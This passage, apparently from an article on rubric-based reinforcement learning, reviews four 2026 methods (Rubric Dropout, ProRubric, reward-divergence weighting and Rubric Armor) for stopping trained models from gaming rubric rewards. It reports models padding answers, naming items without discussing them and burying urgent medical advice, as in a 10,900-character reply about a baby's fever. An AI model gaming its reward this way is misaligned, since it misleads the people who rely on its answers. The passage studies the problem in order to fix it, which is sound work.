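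The judges in this comparison are all AI models, with or without a rubric. Their verdicts on single criteria match those of medical and science experts about as well as experts match each other, but that does not validate their overall preferences. Lukassen and colleagues found that recent judges mark down padding, so some of the preference for the untrained model may reflect a bias against long answers. The fall in factual correctness is harder to explain this way, though the same bias could also lower a long answer's correctness score. Specialists could settle the matter by checking the claims in both sets of answers. The comparison also includes only one run of each main setup, on a fairly small model.

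### Leaving out criteria at random

Two methods from 2026 keep the rubric criteria but change how they determine the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a new random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. It scores all answers to a question with the same reduced rubric, so the scores remain comparable.

Randomly dropping grading criteria during training is meant to make simple tricks unreliable. Suppose two answers each beat their competitors by one point, the first on a single criterion and the second on ten criteria worth 0.1 each. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both answers keep an average lead of 0.5. But the first answer's lead is either 1 or 0, while the second's is usually between about 0.3 and 0.7. Broad improvement therefore gives training a steadier signal than a trick that satisfies one criterion.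 Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o mini as the grader. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored the results on two benchmarks. The table compares ordinary training with training that dropped about half the criteria. "Late" scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Model size and benchmark | Best score, ordinary | Best score, dropout | Late score, ordinary | Late score, dropout |
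|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 31.2% | 31.5% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 67.5% | 69.8% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 27.9% | 28.8% | 23.2% | 26.2% |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 63.2% | 63.4% | 41.6% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 19.8% | 19.8% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 50.3% | 52.3% | 34.4% | 37.8% |

Dropout mostly slows the decline after the peak. The best scores with and without dropout barely differ, and in every row the best score from ordinary training beats dropout's late average. A developer who can recognize the peak would therefore gain more by stopping there than by using dropout. Dropout is more useful when the developer can't recognize the peak, for example because a good judge is too expensive to run often. In Yang and colleagues' setup, the stronger judge cost at least 20 times as much per token as the grader.

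Rubrics often state the same requirement several times. If three criteria all require a clear structure, dropping half the criteria at random removes all three only about one time in eight, and otherwise a bulleted summary is still rewarded. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, which further improved the scores given by the stronger judge. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which answers differed most did worse than ordinary training, scoring 27.0% on HealthBench-Hard late in training.

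### Making criteria count together

The second repair, ProRubric, addresses how rubric points are added up. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that a weighted sum lets a model make up the points lost for a missed decision by giving advice nobody asked for. After ordinary rubric training, a model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case. One criterion was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in verbose text.

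ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient:

reward = Σ W_k · s_k / Σ W_k

W_k is the combined weight of group k. The verdict s_k is 1 only if the answer meets every criterion in the group and avoids a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. A language model forms the groups once, before training.

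If the four criteria of the first rubric for p = 0.03 formed one group, answer A would still score 1 and answer B would drop from 0.5 to 0. The drawback is that an answer with only the right definition would also score 0, so a model halfway to a good answer would get no credit. When the researchers put all criteria into a single group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets they compared in training, so the model had nothing to learn from those sets.

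The researchers trained small Qwen3 models and measured their coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, which are similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, which test whether an answer gets the important decision right for the user. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

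| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the grader | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers did not help much, so length alone does not explain the loss of appropriateness. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed rubrics that omit important failures, and this result shows that adding up the criteria also contributes to the loss. But most of the loss remained, so missing criteria may well account for part of it.

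In medicine, a simpler method in which the grader read the whole checklist and gave one overall score did as well as ProRubric. The benefit there seems to come more from not rewarding each criterion separately than from the particular groups. In science, where criteria require specific derivations, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while the simpler methods recovered at most 3.2.

The researchers also checked the incentives before any training by editing the untrained model's answers and rescoring them. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as an ordinary paraphrase changes it. Under ProRubric, naming an item raised the reward by 2.2 points, and deleting the advice lowered it by 2.2. The clearest difference was for recommending a needless high-risk test, which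 lowered the reward by 5.8 points under ProRubric but raised it by 0.3 under the weighted sum. Any developer can run this kind of check with little compute before training on a new rubric.

ProRubric's appropriateness score is still far below the untrained model's. It still adds scores across groups, so extra material can still raise the total, and its answers average 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The untrained model scores high partly because its cautious answers leave out most of what the detailed criteria require. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers supplied with the rubrics is a stronger alternative to ProRubric. It raised appropriateness to 66.3 and did about as well as ProRubric on HealthBench's detailed criteria. However, it lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice medical exam from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric left it at 65.1%.

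AI judges gave all of these scores, and a blind comparison shows how much such judges can differ. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum in 66% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. In science, the figures were 1% and 90%. The medical finding is therefore reasonably reliable, but whether rubric training harmed the science answers depends almost entirely on which judge is right.

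### Choosing between the repairs

Rubric Dropout changes one line of the training code and needs no extra calls to the grader. ProRubric requires a language model to rewrite every rubric, but it changes how much the model gains from a low-effort addition, while Rubric Dropout leaves the average incentive unchanged. Their published improvements are not comparable, because the two studies used different graders, judges and measures, and neither tested the other's method.

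A third fix does have a direct comparison with dropout. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that conciseness scores fell steadily during training while the total rubric score rose, because few criteria mention conciseness and many reward content. Their method scores answers separately on broad qualities, such as factual reliability or communication style, and weights them equally.

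Late in training, the method beat the better dropout setting by 2.9 points on a chat benchmark and by 1.4 and 4.8 points on two science benchmarks. In medicine, the two scored about the same (55.7 and 55.5), because the medical rubrics had the most even weights to begin with and left less to correct. On GPQA Diamond, one of the science benchmarks, the score rose from 40.7% with ordinary rubric training to 49.7%. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test with an answer key, so that gain does not depend on an AI judge's preferences.

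Weighting criteria equally cannot help if the rubric lacks a necessary criterion. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding missing criteria before training starts. One language model tries to write a bad answer that meets the whole rubric, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. Scoring with the revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method, and models trained with them did best in 13 of 15 settings.

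The method can fix only the defects that its judge detects. If the attacking model wrote answer B for a rubric that didn't require the definition, and the judge shared the common misreading of p-values, the judge would miss the error and the rubric would stay unchanged.
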